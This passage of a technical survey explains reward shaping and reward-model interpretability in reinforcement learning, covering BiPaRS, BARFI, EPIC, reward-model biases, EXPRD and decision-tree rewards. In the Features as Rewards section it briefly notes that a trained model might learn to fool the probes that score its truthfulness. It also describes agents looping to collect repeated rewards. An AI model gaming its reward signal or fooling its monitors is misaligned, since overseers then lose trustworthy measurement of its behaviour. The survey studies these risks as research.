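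The paper proves that a flexible enough learned reward can compensate for certain biases in the learning algorithm. This helps performance, but it gives an auditor the same difficulty as the tuned rewards in Hungry Thirsty, because a number in the reward might reflect quirks of the algorithm rather than anyone's priorities.

The researchers compared three ways of using a supplied term. Their version of cart-pole allows 500 steps, and on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, a score near 1 is close to the best possible:

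| Method | Cart-pole, good term | Cart-pole, bad term | Mountain Car, good term | Mountain Car, partly good term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based formula | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These results match those of BiPaRS. Simply adding a good shaping term to the reward worked as well as the learned reward or slightly better, but performance collapsed when the term was bad, whereas BARFI lost very little. On a simulated running robot, all the methods appeared to learn with the original effort penalty, but only BARFI and a variant of it made progress with a penalty four times larger. Neither paper shows a learned reward beating one that a skilled person had carefully tuned.

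### Safe shaping that slows learning

The cart-pole results for the potential-based formula look reversed because Gupta and colleagues gave scores to pairs of states and actions, while the theorem about potentials covers scores given to states alone. When the terms cancel along a run, the negative of the current action's score remains. A bonus therefore discourages the actions it was meant to encourage, whether they are good or bad. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold for such terms.

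The partly good term on Mountain Car rewards high speed, which is part of the state, so the theorem may apply in that column. But the table has no agent trained without shaping, so the results don't rule out that the formula failed to help there without doing any harm.

Gupta and colleagues' proof is better evidence that shaping can hurt learning even when it leaves the best policies unchanged. Many algorithms use policy gradients, which make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every return that starts in state s. Gupta and colleagues show that this leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates more variable.

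Suppose an agent is equally likely to take a good action, followed by a return of 2, or a bad one, followed by 0. A positive update makes the good action more likely. Ignoring a constant factor, the update is the return after the good action and minus the return after the bad one:

| Potential of the state | Update after the good action | Update after the bad action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
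| −10 | 12 | −10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a potential of −10, which "minus the distance to the charger" would give to a square ten steps away, the agent's updates are correct on average, but half of them push it strongly the wrong way. With a potential of 1, the average return from the state, every update is correct. Many algorithms subtract an estimate of the average return for this reason, which can remove much of the noise that a poor potential adds.

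### Guarantees, cost and missing safety tests

Learned weights can also remove a guarantee that the supplied term had. Suppose the cart keeps its safe potentials of 0, 1 and 0, but the shaping has a weight of 1 at A and 0 at B. Stepping forward from A still earns 0.9, but stepping back no longer incurs a penalty, so the loop is now worth 4.74 and the straight run 3.6. Bahrpeyma makes a similar point about weights that change over time, and explains that the weight must go inside the potential to preserve the cancellation.

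The outer problem would probably detect this loop, since its true return is 0, but measuring return during training does not guarantee that. Bahrpeyma's survey, completed in August 2026, compares about twenty adaptive shaping methods and finds none that both selects its shaping by measured return and exactly preserves the optimal policies, though the theory does not rule out such a method. The survey also reports that later work disproved the guarantee claimed for dynamic potential-based advice, one of the baselines in the BiPaRS experiments.

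Bahrpeyma identifies the amount of computation required as the main limitation of this family of methods, because the outer problem adds a second layer of optimisation. Results can also vary with the random seed, the arbitrary number used to initialise a training run. A program that chooses weights by comparing runs may therefore select weights that did well because of a lucky seed, not because they gave a better reward.

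BARFI needs less computing power and memory because it estimates how the finished policy would shift if the reward changed slightly, without storing every step of training. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, update the policy and the reward in a single loop and avoid computing second derivatives, which is slow. They prove that their algorithm converges, though not necessarily to the best reward. Halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the number of samples by 1,024, or by 8 for an easier version of the inner problem that keeps giving the agent a bonus for acting randomly. These are worst-case bounds, and the experiments involved a small grid and a language model that writes happy tweets. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes scoring the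 outer problem on validation environments, which could expose weights that suit only the training conditions.

None of the experiments with BiPaRS or BARFI was safety-critical. The closest was the one with the torque limit, which earlier research had used as a safety constraint. Hu and colleagues say they cared only about the true reward, and their method raised the torque on the hopper and a two-legged walker. That was the right result for the experiment, but a designer may add a shaping term because the true reward leaves something out. If a driving reward counts progress and crashes but not passengers' comfort, maximizing that reward in the outer problem may cancel a shaping penalty for harsh braking.

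The agent also has to act on a bad shaping term before the algorithm can learn to lower its weight. BiPaRS starts with every weight at 1, and BARFI first collects experience under the unweighted sum of the original reward and the shaping terms. That is harmless in a simulator, but in a hospital it would mean giving patients doses chosen under an unchecked reward.

Finally, the outer problem needs the true reward to arrive often enough to learn from. In cart-pole, the pole keeps falling until the agent improves, but a car that already drives well rarely crashes.

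## Looking inside neural reward models

BiPaRS leaves the designer's shaping term in the formula, where anyone can read it, but a neural reward model has no such term. It uses many parameters to compute one number from an image or a list of measurements. A person has to run experiments on the network to learn which inputs produce a high number.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied neural-network interpretability methods to rewards learned for small control tasks. They believed they were the first to apply such methods to rewards. They studied rewards as well as policies because a goal can be much simpler than the means of reaching it. They borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger being driven through an unfamiliar city by a friend can't predict the turns, but can predict that they will arrive at the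 airport.

### A rule that happened to work

Their first task was a grid, shown as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. A goal block appeared in the top left or bottom right corner with equal probability, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The researchers recorded an expert agent and trained a network to predict the true reward of each step from the images before and after it. Training on the true reward made this a favourable test, since human feedback would have been noisier.

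A saliency map colours each pixel according to how strongly the predicted reward responds to a tiny change in that pixel. The correct rule needs both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. But the map showed that the network responded almost entirely to the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible in the second image and 1 if not. This rule is right throughout the training data, because the agent hides the goal block on reaching it.

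They tested the guess with counterfactual inputs, images they had edited to separate the two rules:

| Edited image | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | a negative number |

The guess was essentially right. The researchers then trained agents on this faulty reward in a grid with two goals, where its outputs were wrong at almost every step. They did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The faulty reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly lower for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option.

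The researchers also predicted a case in which the reward would fail. If the grid contained an object that removed every goal block, the agent would head for that object and earn nothing under the true reward. They described this environment but did not build it.

### Reading the score off the screen

The researchers blurred one region of the screen at a time in two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the reward depended most on the ball, which makes sense because the player scores by hitting bricks with it. In Seaquest, it depended most on the score display. Seaquest updates its display in the same step as the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. This wouldn't work in Breakout, which updates its display one step too late.

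When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout reward model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's output became much noisier. They then trained agents on both, with these results in true game points:

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
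| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score display lowered the points of agents trained on the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although judging by the maps alone, the drop should have been larger in Seaquest. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, even though that reward doesn't depend on it, so some of the differences may come from the changed images the agents saw or from variation between training runs. The Breakout model had a sensible map, but agents trained on it earned well under half as many points as those trained on the true reward.

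Michaud and colleagues warn that saliency maps often highlight changes in reward that don't matter. Multiplying every reward by 100 greatly changes the outputs but doesn't change the best policy, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can make the agent go somewhere else. Ordinary interpretability methods measure the size of a change but not its effect on which policy is best. They also caution that their own methods can reveal a fault in a reward model but can't show that it has none.

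### One goal, many columns of numbers

Potential-based shaping can also make a simple reward hard to recognise. Extend the cart's corridor to five squares, A to E, with the charger on E. The cart can move one square forward or back, except that from A it can only go forward. Reaching E pays 3 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. Now add shaping with the arbitrary potentials Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = −1, Φ(C) = 4, Φ(D) = 1 and Φ(E) = 0:

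| Move | Goal reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | −2.9 |
| B to C | 0 | 4.6 |
| C to D | 0 | −3.1 |
| D to E | 3 | 2.0 |
| B to A | 0 | 2.8 |
| C to B | 0 | −4.9 |
| D to C | 0 | 2.6 |

The best policy under the rewards in the last column is still "always forward", and the straight run's return has dropped by Φ(A), from 2.187 to 0.187. But the column seems to describe a cart that should get to C and be wary of going on to D. From D, backing away gives a higher reward than reaching the charger.

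A reader who has only the last column can recover the goal by looking for a second potential, Ψ, that cancels the first. Suppose that moves between A and B really pay nothing. Then

−2.9 + 0.9Ψ(B) − Ψ(A) = 0

2.8 + 0.9Ψ(A) − Ψ(B) = 0

These equations give Ψ(A) = −2 and Ψ(B) = 1. Setting the reward for moving from B to C to zero gives Ψ(C) = −4, and doing the same for C to D gives Ψ(D) = −1. The rewards for the two remaining backward moves are then zero without further adjustment, which supports the original guess. With Ψ(E) = 0, the reward for moving from D to E becomes 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which is the plain goal reward.

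Ψ(E) must stay fixed at zero. If the reader could adjust it too, a value of about −3.33 would make every reward zero. The column would then be as simple as possible, but it would no longer show the goal.

### Searching for a simpler equivalent

Jenner and Gleave (2022) automated this search in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Their program evaluates the reward model on a set of steps, without needing access to its internals. It then adds a potential-based term and adjusts the potential to make the resulting rewards as simple as it can. In a small grid the potential is a table with one number per square, and in larger tasks it can be a neural network.

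They measured simplicity in two main ways. The sparsity measure is the average absolute size of the rewards, or the average of log(1 + size), which penalises a few large rewards less. The smoothness measure is the average change from one reward to the next, so it favours rewards that change slowly during a run. A count of the non-zero rewards would also measure sparsity, but it changes in jumps, like the original alignment score.

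These measures don't always recover the reward that the designer wrote. In the corridor, the average size is 0.43 for the goal reward and 3.27 after shaping, but an equivalent reward averages only 0.22. It gives zero reward for every forward move, even the one onto the charger, and penalties of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.57 for backing up from B, C and D. This version is easy to read, but a reader might not realise that the charger is the goal. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several measures and showing people all the results, which would help here.

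In a 10 × 10 grid, a simple goal reward was disguised with three kinds of shaping, based on distance, negative distance, and random numbers. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It also worked on a reward for following a diagonal path to the goal.

Learned rewards were harder to interpret. The researchers trained some on artificial preferences and others on expert demonstrations, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which fits a reward and a policy together. In the grid, the preference-trained rewards still looked noisy after preprocessing, though the goal was usually somewhat easier to see. The AIRL rewards differed more from the true reward, and no potential-based shaping could remove the difference.

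On Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car, preprocessing made learned rewards considerably simpler but left some noise. When the researchers applied the same preprocessing to shaped versions of the true reward, the results were clean for the simpler potentials, so they conclude that the leftover noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. An auditor would want to see those errors, even though they make the reward harder to read.

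Jenner and Gleave judged readability by looking at the plots themselves and did not test them on other readers. The Mountain Car plots covered only expert runs, so they could not show mistakes in states that an expert avoids. Jenner and Gleave also acknowledge that shaping can affect learning, so an agent trained on the original reward may not behave as the simplified reward suggests.

The equivalence may also be stricter than necessary, because it has to hold in every environment. If an auditor knows that an action leads to two outcomes equally often, rewards of 3 and 1 for those outcomes can become 2 and 2 without affecting the best policy. Allowing such changes could simplify the reward further, but the simplified reward would no longer be safe to use if the odds changed.

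### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A related method compares two rewards without trying to make either readable. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance, which first replaces each reward R(s, a, s') for taking action a in state s and reaching s' with

R(s, a, s') + average of [γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

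where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the average by the same amount, so the shaping cancels. The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences in scale.

In a simulated maze, a reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on it did about as well as those trained on the true one. Two AIRL rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them did far worse.

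The measured distance between two rewards depends on which steps are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a trap reward called Mirage, identical to the true reward except near one remote spot that gave a higher reward than the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from a randomly moving agent and almost zero on an expert's steps. It rose to 0.40 only when the sample mixed both kinds of behaviour. This is a serious weakness for a safety audit, since the auditor may not know where to look.

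The averaging also includes impossible steps, such as a jump from A to E in the corridor. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may give inaccurate values for such steps because they were absent from its training data. *STARC* (2023) places EPIC in a broader family of measures that remove shaping and standardise the scale before comparing rewards. Outside benchmarks, however, there is seldom a true reward to compare against.

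### Scoring every one-word answer

Much of the work since then has been on the reward models that developers use to train language models. Such a model takes a question and an answer and returns a score that is supposed to predict human preference. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

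Two reward models from the same developer gave their top scores to "LOVE" and "freedom". One gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the other gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers suggest that these words occur too often in the rejected answers that developers use to teach harmlessness.

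Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. In many of the models, this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, although a reward model is supposed to judge quality, not frequency. Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking. Evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions.

Christian and colleagues then compared the models with 1.8 million choices from a website where people vote on pairs of things and concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between models and people, and 0.55 between pairs of models. People ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not, so low agreement doesn't prove that the models are wrong. The disagreement among the models does show that developers can't treat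 them as interchangeable.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some of the disagreement to the language models from which developers build reward models. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. The difference remained even when the preference data and training procedure were identical. Someone who inspected only the preference data would therefore miss one source of the reward.

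One-word answers are an artificial test, and the researchers did not measure how these oddities affect a language model trained on the scores. Other work looks at full answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models still had biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. A linear adjustment inside the model reduced the simpler biases but not others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to propose features that could explain a reward model's preference, such as needless length, and that a small edit could add or remove. This resembles the counterfactual method Michaud and colleagues used on the grid.

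### Contributions that aren't causes

Some researchers study the network's internal calculations directly. *SAFER* (2025) examines the safety judgements of reward models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts that people may be able to name. These reward models compute their final score as a weighted sum, so *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) can split the score exactly into contributions from the network's components, much as one can split a hand-weighted reward into its terms.

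Nadaf tested whether the components with the largest contributions also had the largest effects on the score. He swapped the activity of one component at a time between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured the change in score. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another. In one comparison, the last layer made the largest contribution, but the first layer had the largest effect.

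Part of this was predictable, because a swap in the first layer changes everything the network computes afterwards. The test also used only one pair of answers for each of three categories, so the exact correlations mean little. Still, the test gives a clear example of a reward that splits exactly into a sum whose terms don't show what caused the score.

### Rewards built from a network's own features

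*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) turns information inside a network into a reward, whereas the research so far tries to explain a finished reward. The goal was to stop Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, from stating falsehoods. Checking each claim with a larger model and a web search is expensive, but Gemma's internal activity often indicates whether a claim is doubtful.

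A larger model labels examples, and small networks called probes are trained to predict those labels from a smaller model's internal activity. Two probes find claims and flag the doubtful ones. The smaller model must then keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two more probes score its retractions and corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model can't raise its reward by changing the activity they measure.

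The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims unaided, while 13 came from repairing claims and 35 from leaving the repairs in the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims in what it wrote next. An untrained model with the same detectors and inserted repairs achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The researchers estimate that scoring 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for the larger model with web search. The larger model also judged the final results, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both training and evaluation, though the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

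Each probe has a clear name, such as "correction", but the name describes only what the probe's labels were meant to measure. A person still can't trace a score of 0.8 to its reasons. When the researchers inspected which words the probes gave weight to, they found that the weight usually fell on the names and relationships in a claim. This inspection is useful, but it is another kind of saliency map and has the same limits. The researchers also warn that with more training a model might learn to fool the probes instead of being accurate.

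### What carries over to control

None of these language studies tested driving, treatment or robot control, but their methods should carry over to some extent. Nadaf's comparison can be applied to any reward network that ends in a weighted sum. Scoring every possible action is easy for the sepsis agent, which has 25 doses to choose from, though nobody could cover every combination of its 48 patient measurements. A control reward built on a pretrained network might inherit that network's biases, while one trained from random parameters has no pretrained biases to inherit. Probes would need reliable training labels and a network that already represents something like an imminent collision.

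Reward scores are harder to interpret in control tasks than in language models. A language reward model usually scores a whole answer at once, so the potential-based ambiguity only adds a constant for each question and doesn't change the ranking of answers. A control reward scores individual steps, and in the corridor an arbitrary potential gave backing away from the charger a higher reward than reaching it. A potential could also change the order of doses in Tan and colleagues' plot of average reward by dose for their sepsis model. A clinician might then reject a sound reward because the wrong dose scores higher, or accept a bad one because its plot looks sensible.

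## Computing a reward that is both sparse and informative

Jenner and Gleave's program simplifies a reward that already exists. A designer can instead make simplicity a condition of the calculation that produces the reward. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), do this with a program called EXPRD. It starts from a task that pays only at the goal and computes a replacement reward with three properties:

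- Invariance: any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal for the original task.
- Informativeness: the rewards of the next few steps already separate good actions from bad ones.
- Sparseness: the reward is non-zero in only a few states, which the researchers use as a stand-in for interpretability.

EXPRD makes the reward as informative as it can within a fixed invariance constraint and a sparseness budget. Its invariance is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which keeps every optimal policy. For example, if two routes to the goal are equally short, EXPRD's reward may favour one of them.

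### Three rewards for one corridor

The most informative reward comes from the potential that Klassen called ideal, the optimal value function. Let V\*(s) be the best return attainable from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the best return attainable after taking action a there. The shaped reward is

R(s, a) + γ × average V\*(s') − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

because the first two terms are Q\*(s, a) by definition. For the best action, Q\* equals V\*, so it scores zero. Every other action scores minus exactly what it loses. An agent that compares only immediate rewards already acts optimally. But nearly every state has at least one bad action, so nearly every state carries a number.

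Take a corridor of seven squares, A to G, where reaching the charger on G pays 3 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9, and the cart can move forward or back, except on A, where it can only go forward. The table gives the reward for each forward move, then for each move back:

| Square | Goal only | Two subgoals | Optimal value as potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −0.37 |
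| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −0.42 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, −0.46 |
| E | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −0.51 |
| F | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, −0.57 |

With the goal-only reward, it takes the sum of five steps of reward to show that moving forward from B is better than moving back. Using the potential makes one step enough on every square, but it also gives five of the six squares a non-zero reward.

The middle column uses D and E as subgoals. The cart gets a reward of 1 for crossing from D to E and -1 for crossing back. It now needs to look three steps ahead on B, two on C and one on the other squares. Without the penalty, the cart would get more reward by shuttling between D and E than by going on to the charger, as in the three-square corridor, and EXPRD's invariance constraint rules that out.

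To score a reward, the program compares each inferior action with the best one. Let L be what the inferior action really loses over the whole run. Let g be how much worse it looks under the new reward after a limited number of steps, if the agent acts optimally after the first. Then

informativeness = − sum of max(0, L − g)

where the sum covers all states, all inferior actions and several numbers of steps. On B, L is 0.37. After three steps g is 0 under the goal-only reward, a shortfall of 0.37, and 0.81 with the two subgoals, which leaves no shortfall. With the optimal value as potential, g equals L after any number of steps, so the total is 0, the highest possible score.

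### Choosing the subgoals

For a fixed set of subgoals, finding the most informative reward is a concave optimisation problem with linear constraints, which standard software can solve efficiently. Choosing the subgoals is harder because even a grid with 48 candidate squares has about 1.7 million possible sets of five.

EXPRD builds the set of subgoals greedily. At each step, it tries every remaining candidate alongside the subgoals already chosen and keeps the one that helps most. Picking five subgoals from 48 squares takes 230 optimisations. A designer can also specify the subgoals or give the program a preference for some states over others.

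A greedy search can miss a pair of squares that help only in combination. Devidze and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the greedy set still achieves at least a fraction 1 − e⁻ᶜ of the improvement from the best set of the same size. The constant c depends on the task and is at most 1, so the guaranteed fraction is at most about 63%, and it is below 10% if c is 0.1.

The proof adds a penalty for large rewards to the score. It assumes that the score's curvature stays within fixed bounds, that the computed rewards stay some distance from their limits, and that every unchosen state would still make a noticeable difference. The last assumption is hard to meet, since a single useless square can reduce c to zero, and then the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee also applies to the informativeness score, and only experiments can show whether a better score means faster learning.

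### Four rooms

The first experiment used a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the top right corner and then moving right, and 10% of the time a different action replaced the one it chose. The discount factor was 0.95. The agent kept a table of values, and the researchers averaged 40 runs. Devidze's thesis gives the number of training episodes needed to reach 75% and 95% of full performance on the true reward:

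| Reward | Squares with a non-zero reward | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 1 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Five hand-picked subgoals, hand-set rewards | 6 | never | never |
| Same five subgoals, rewards from EXPRD | 6 | 773 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, three subgoals | 4 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, five subgoals | 6 | 280 | 822 |
| Potential computed from the hand-set reward | 49 | 79 | 146 |
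| EXPRD, no limit on subgoals | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| Optimal value as potential | 49 | 5 | 15 |

The hand-set reward gave 1 for a correct move at each subgoal and −1 for any other move there. The agent settled on a bad policy, even though four of the subgoals were doorways, which seem like sensible choices. The cause was probably the familiar problem of an agent looping to collect the same reward repeatedly. Ignoring random slips, stepping back and forth through the last doorway forever is worth about 10.3, while going through once and walking to the goal is worth about 8.7.

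EXPRD repaired the reward but kept the hand-picked subgoals. An agent trained on the repaired reward still took 14,252 episodes to reach 95%, compared with 822 for an agent trained with the five subgoals the program chose. The thesis reports that the program also picked doorways, but the hand-picked set already contained all four, so a person's sense of which places matter was apparently not enough to find the most useful set.

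Learning was 25 times faster with five well-chosen subgoals than with the goal-only reward, and another 55 times faster with the optimal-value potential. Sparseness therefore slowed learning by a factor of 55 in this experiment. That matters little on a grid with 49 squares, where 822 episodes run very quickly, but it could matter a great deal on a robot.

The informativeness score predicted learning speed only roughly. The last two rewards in the table had perfect scores, yet one took six times as many episodes as the other. The potential computed from the hand-set reward scored slightly worse than EXPRD's five subgoals (−0.080 against −0.071), but the agent learned more than five times as fast with it.

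### A key and a continuous line

In the second experiment, the agent moved along a line from 0 to 1. It had to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and take it beyond 0.9. Because location is continuous, EXPRD can't treat every state separately. The researchers divided the line into 20 segments and grouped states by segment and by whether the agent had the key. They computed a reward for each of these 40 groups and applied it to every state in the group.

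An agent trained on the goal-only reward failed to learn the task. Agents did much better with EXPRD's rewards, whether EXPRD was limited to five subgoals or had all 40 groups available, and with a potential based on the 40 groups. With five subgoals, EXPRD assigned a high reward to picking up the key in the right place, which a human designer would probably have done too. The thesis reports similar but slightly weaker results for an agent that used a neural network and the exact location.

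The invariance guarantee is weaker here. A theorem in the thesis shows that the resulting policies are nearly optimal if locations in the same group behave alike, but in this task they don't. A move covers about 0.075, so agents starting at opposite ends of a segment 0.05 wide usually land in different segments. Given that difference, the theorem's bound on the loss is far larger than the 10 points available, so only the experiment supports using the method on this task.

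### Rewards that follow the learner

EXPRD computes its reward once, though an agent that has mastered the first doorway no longer needs help there. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an adaptive successor, EXPADARD, which recomputes the reward as training proceeds. Its measure of informativeness estimates how much the agent's current policy would improve after one update on a candidate reward. In the simplest version, each state contributes

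sum over actions of p² × (A − average A) × (r − average r)

Here p is the probability that the agent currently takes the action, A is the action's true advantage (how much better or worse it is than what a good target policy would do), and r is the candidate reward. The averages are over the agent's choices. The total gives more weight to states that both the agent and the target policy visit often.

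Suppose that moving back is worth 0.5 less than moving forward, and the candidate reward gives 1 for moving forward and 0 for moving back. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the state contributes 0.0625 to the program's objective. Once the agent moves forward 99% of the time, the same reward contributes about 0.0001, so changing rewards in other states would improve the objective more.

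EXPADARD also works with other definitions of a simple reward. In the four-room task, the researchers divided the grid into ten blocks and required each action to earn the same reward throughout a block, which left 40 numbers to set. In the key task, they used a small tree of conditions, such as whether the agent has the key, which left 15 numbers to set. They designed the tree in advance, whereas other methods learn one from people's preferences.

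Agents learned faster with EXPADARD than with the goal-only reward, EXPRD, or a reward that satisfied the same constraints but ignored informativeness. The advantage was larger where adapting should help most, in a group of agents that started with different bad habits, such as taking a wrong action half the time at doorways. Both tasks were small, and the researchers warn that changing rewards could make learning unstable.

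Adapting the reward makes it harder for readers to understand, an effect the experiments did not measure. The program could change the reward every five episodes, and some runs lasted at least 200,000 episodes, which allows for 40,000 versions. Each version may be simple, but, as with the changing weights in BiPaRS, the last one doesn't fully explain the policy. The researchers also tried updating every 1,000 episodes, which would leave an auditor with about 200 versions, and found less variation between runs and no loss of performance.

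### Solving the task first

EXPRD needs the optimal values and policies of the original task to compute a reward, and anyone who has these could give the agent the policy directly. Devidze and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as rewards for people learning from educational games or training simulators, since a policy can't be copied into a person. They also suggest that a sparse reward would be easier to check for tampering.

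Nobody has the optimal policy for driving or sepsis treatment. The paper notes that the constraints can be adapted to approximate values, but the new reward then preserves whichever policy is best under those values. If a patient model overestimates the benefit of low doses for the sickest patients, EXPRD could produce a short, clear reward for undertreating them. The 2024 theory helps by allowing a target policy that is good but not optimal, though someone still has to establish that it is good.

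The thesis also presents EXPLORS, a method that does not require a solved task. The agent learns its own reward during training and earns a bonus for exploring. For the key task, that reward is a neural network, so it lacks the constraint that made the earlier method's reward readable.

### Sparse rewards and human readers

None of these experiments measured whether people understand sparse rewards better. Devidze states that the evaluations used only reinforcement learning agents and leaves user studies to future work. The study proposed in the thesis would test whether people learn a task faster from such rewards, for example in a surgical simulator, but not whether an auditor can find a mistake in a reward.

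Counting non-zero states may not be a good substitute for asking readers. In the seven-square corridor, the goal-only reward is non-zero in one square and the optimal-value reward in five. But the average size, one of the measures Jenner and Gleave used, is 0.27 for the goal-only reward and 0.21 for the optimal-value reward. Which reward is simpler therefore depends on which of two reasonable measures is used. Removing the penalty on E also makes the two-subgoal reward sparser, but it sends the cart round in a loop.

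With a sparse reward, an auditor knows where to look. In the four-room task, EXPRD's five-subgoal reward is non-zero in only six squares, and an auditor could check all of them. But with four actions per square there may be 24 numbers, and an optimisation over the whole grid sets the size of each. If one of them is −3, the auditor can see which move it penalises but not why it isn't −2. The tree in the key task may be easier to follow because every number has a stated condition, even though a tree can assign a non-zero reward to every state and so fail EXPRD's test of sparseness completely.

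## Decision-tree rewards for flying a fast jet

An algorithm can also learn a tree of conditions from preferences, so nobody has to design the tree in advance. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) tried this on simulated fast jets in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*. They trained some agents on tree rewards and others on neural reward models, and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The difference in results is an estimate of how much performance an agent loses when its learned reward is readable.

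Pilots take years to learn to handle fast jets. According to Bewley and colleagues, experts "know good handling when they see it" but can't always explain why, so comparing two flights is easier for them than writing down reward weights. The researchers worked with engineers at the aerospace company Thales. They wanted a reward function that could be used to score a trainee's flight and explain the score, and an agent that could demonstrate good flying in a simulator.

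However, no pilots took part in the experiments. The researchers wrote a formula for each task, and a program marked as preferred whichever of two flights had the higher return under it. This gave them a true reward to measure the trees against. It also means the results concern how well a tree can recover a formula, and pilots may judge flights quite differently.

### Three tasks and thirty features

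A flight lasts up to 20 or 25 steps of about a second each. The agent controls the pitch, roll, yaw and thrust of one jet, and a second jet serves as a reference.

- **Follow.** The reference jet flies straight and level, in the opposite direction to the agent's jet at the start. The agent has to turn round and fly along the same path.
- **Chase.** The reference jet moves erratically. The agent has to stay about 20 units away, keep the other jet in sight and remain above an altitude of 50.
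- **Land.** The agent has to approach a runway safely from a random starting position. The reference jet marks the ideal landing position.

The formula for Chase is

reward = −( |distance − 20| + 10 × sight error + 5 × roll + 100 × [altitude below 50] )

The sight error is the angle between the direction the jet is pointing and the direction to the other jet. The penalty for one step below the altitude limit is the same as for being 100 units further from the ideal distance. The penalty at a distance of zero is only 20, the same as at a distance of 40, so the formula does little to discourage a collision. The researchers spent several hours on the formulas and regard them as reasonable examples among many.

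The formula for Follow has three terms and the one for Land has fifteen. All the terms use a list of 30 features, such as distance, altitude and g-force, which the researchers drew up with engineers. The trees and networks also used this list, so the information needed to recover each formula was always available. Real pilots might judge a flight by something that isn't on the list.

### From preferences to a tree

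A reward tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The answers lead each step of a flight to one leaf of the tree, and every leaf has a fixed reward. The program builds the tree in four stages:

1. **Score the flights.** It fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives higher scores to the flights that won more of their comparisons.
2. **Assign rewards to leaves.** It divides each flight's score equally among the flight's steps. A leaf's reward is the average for all the steps that end up there.
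3. **Grow the tree.** It tries every possible question at every leaf and adds the one that leaves the fewest preferences wrongly predicted. It repeats this until no question helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
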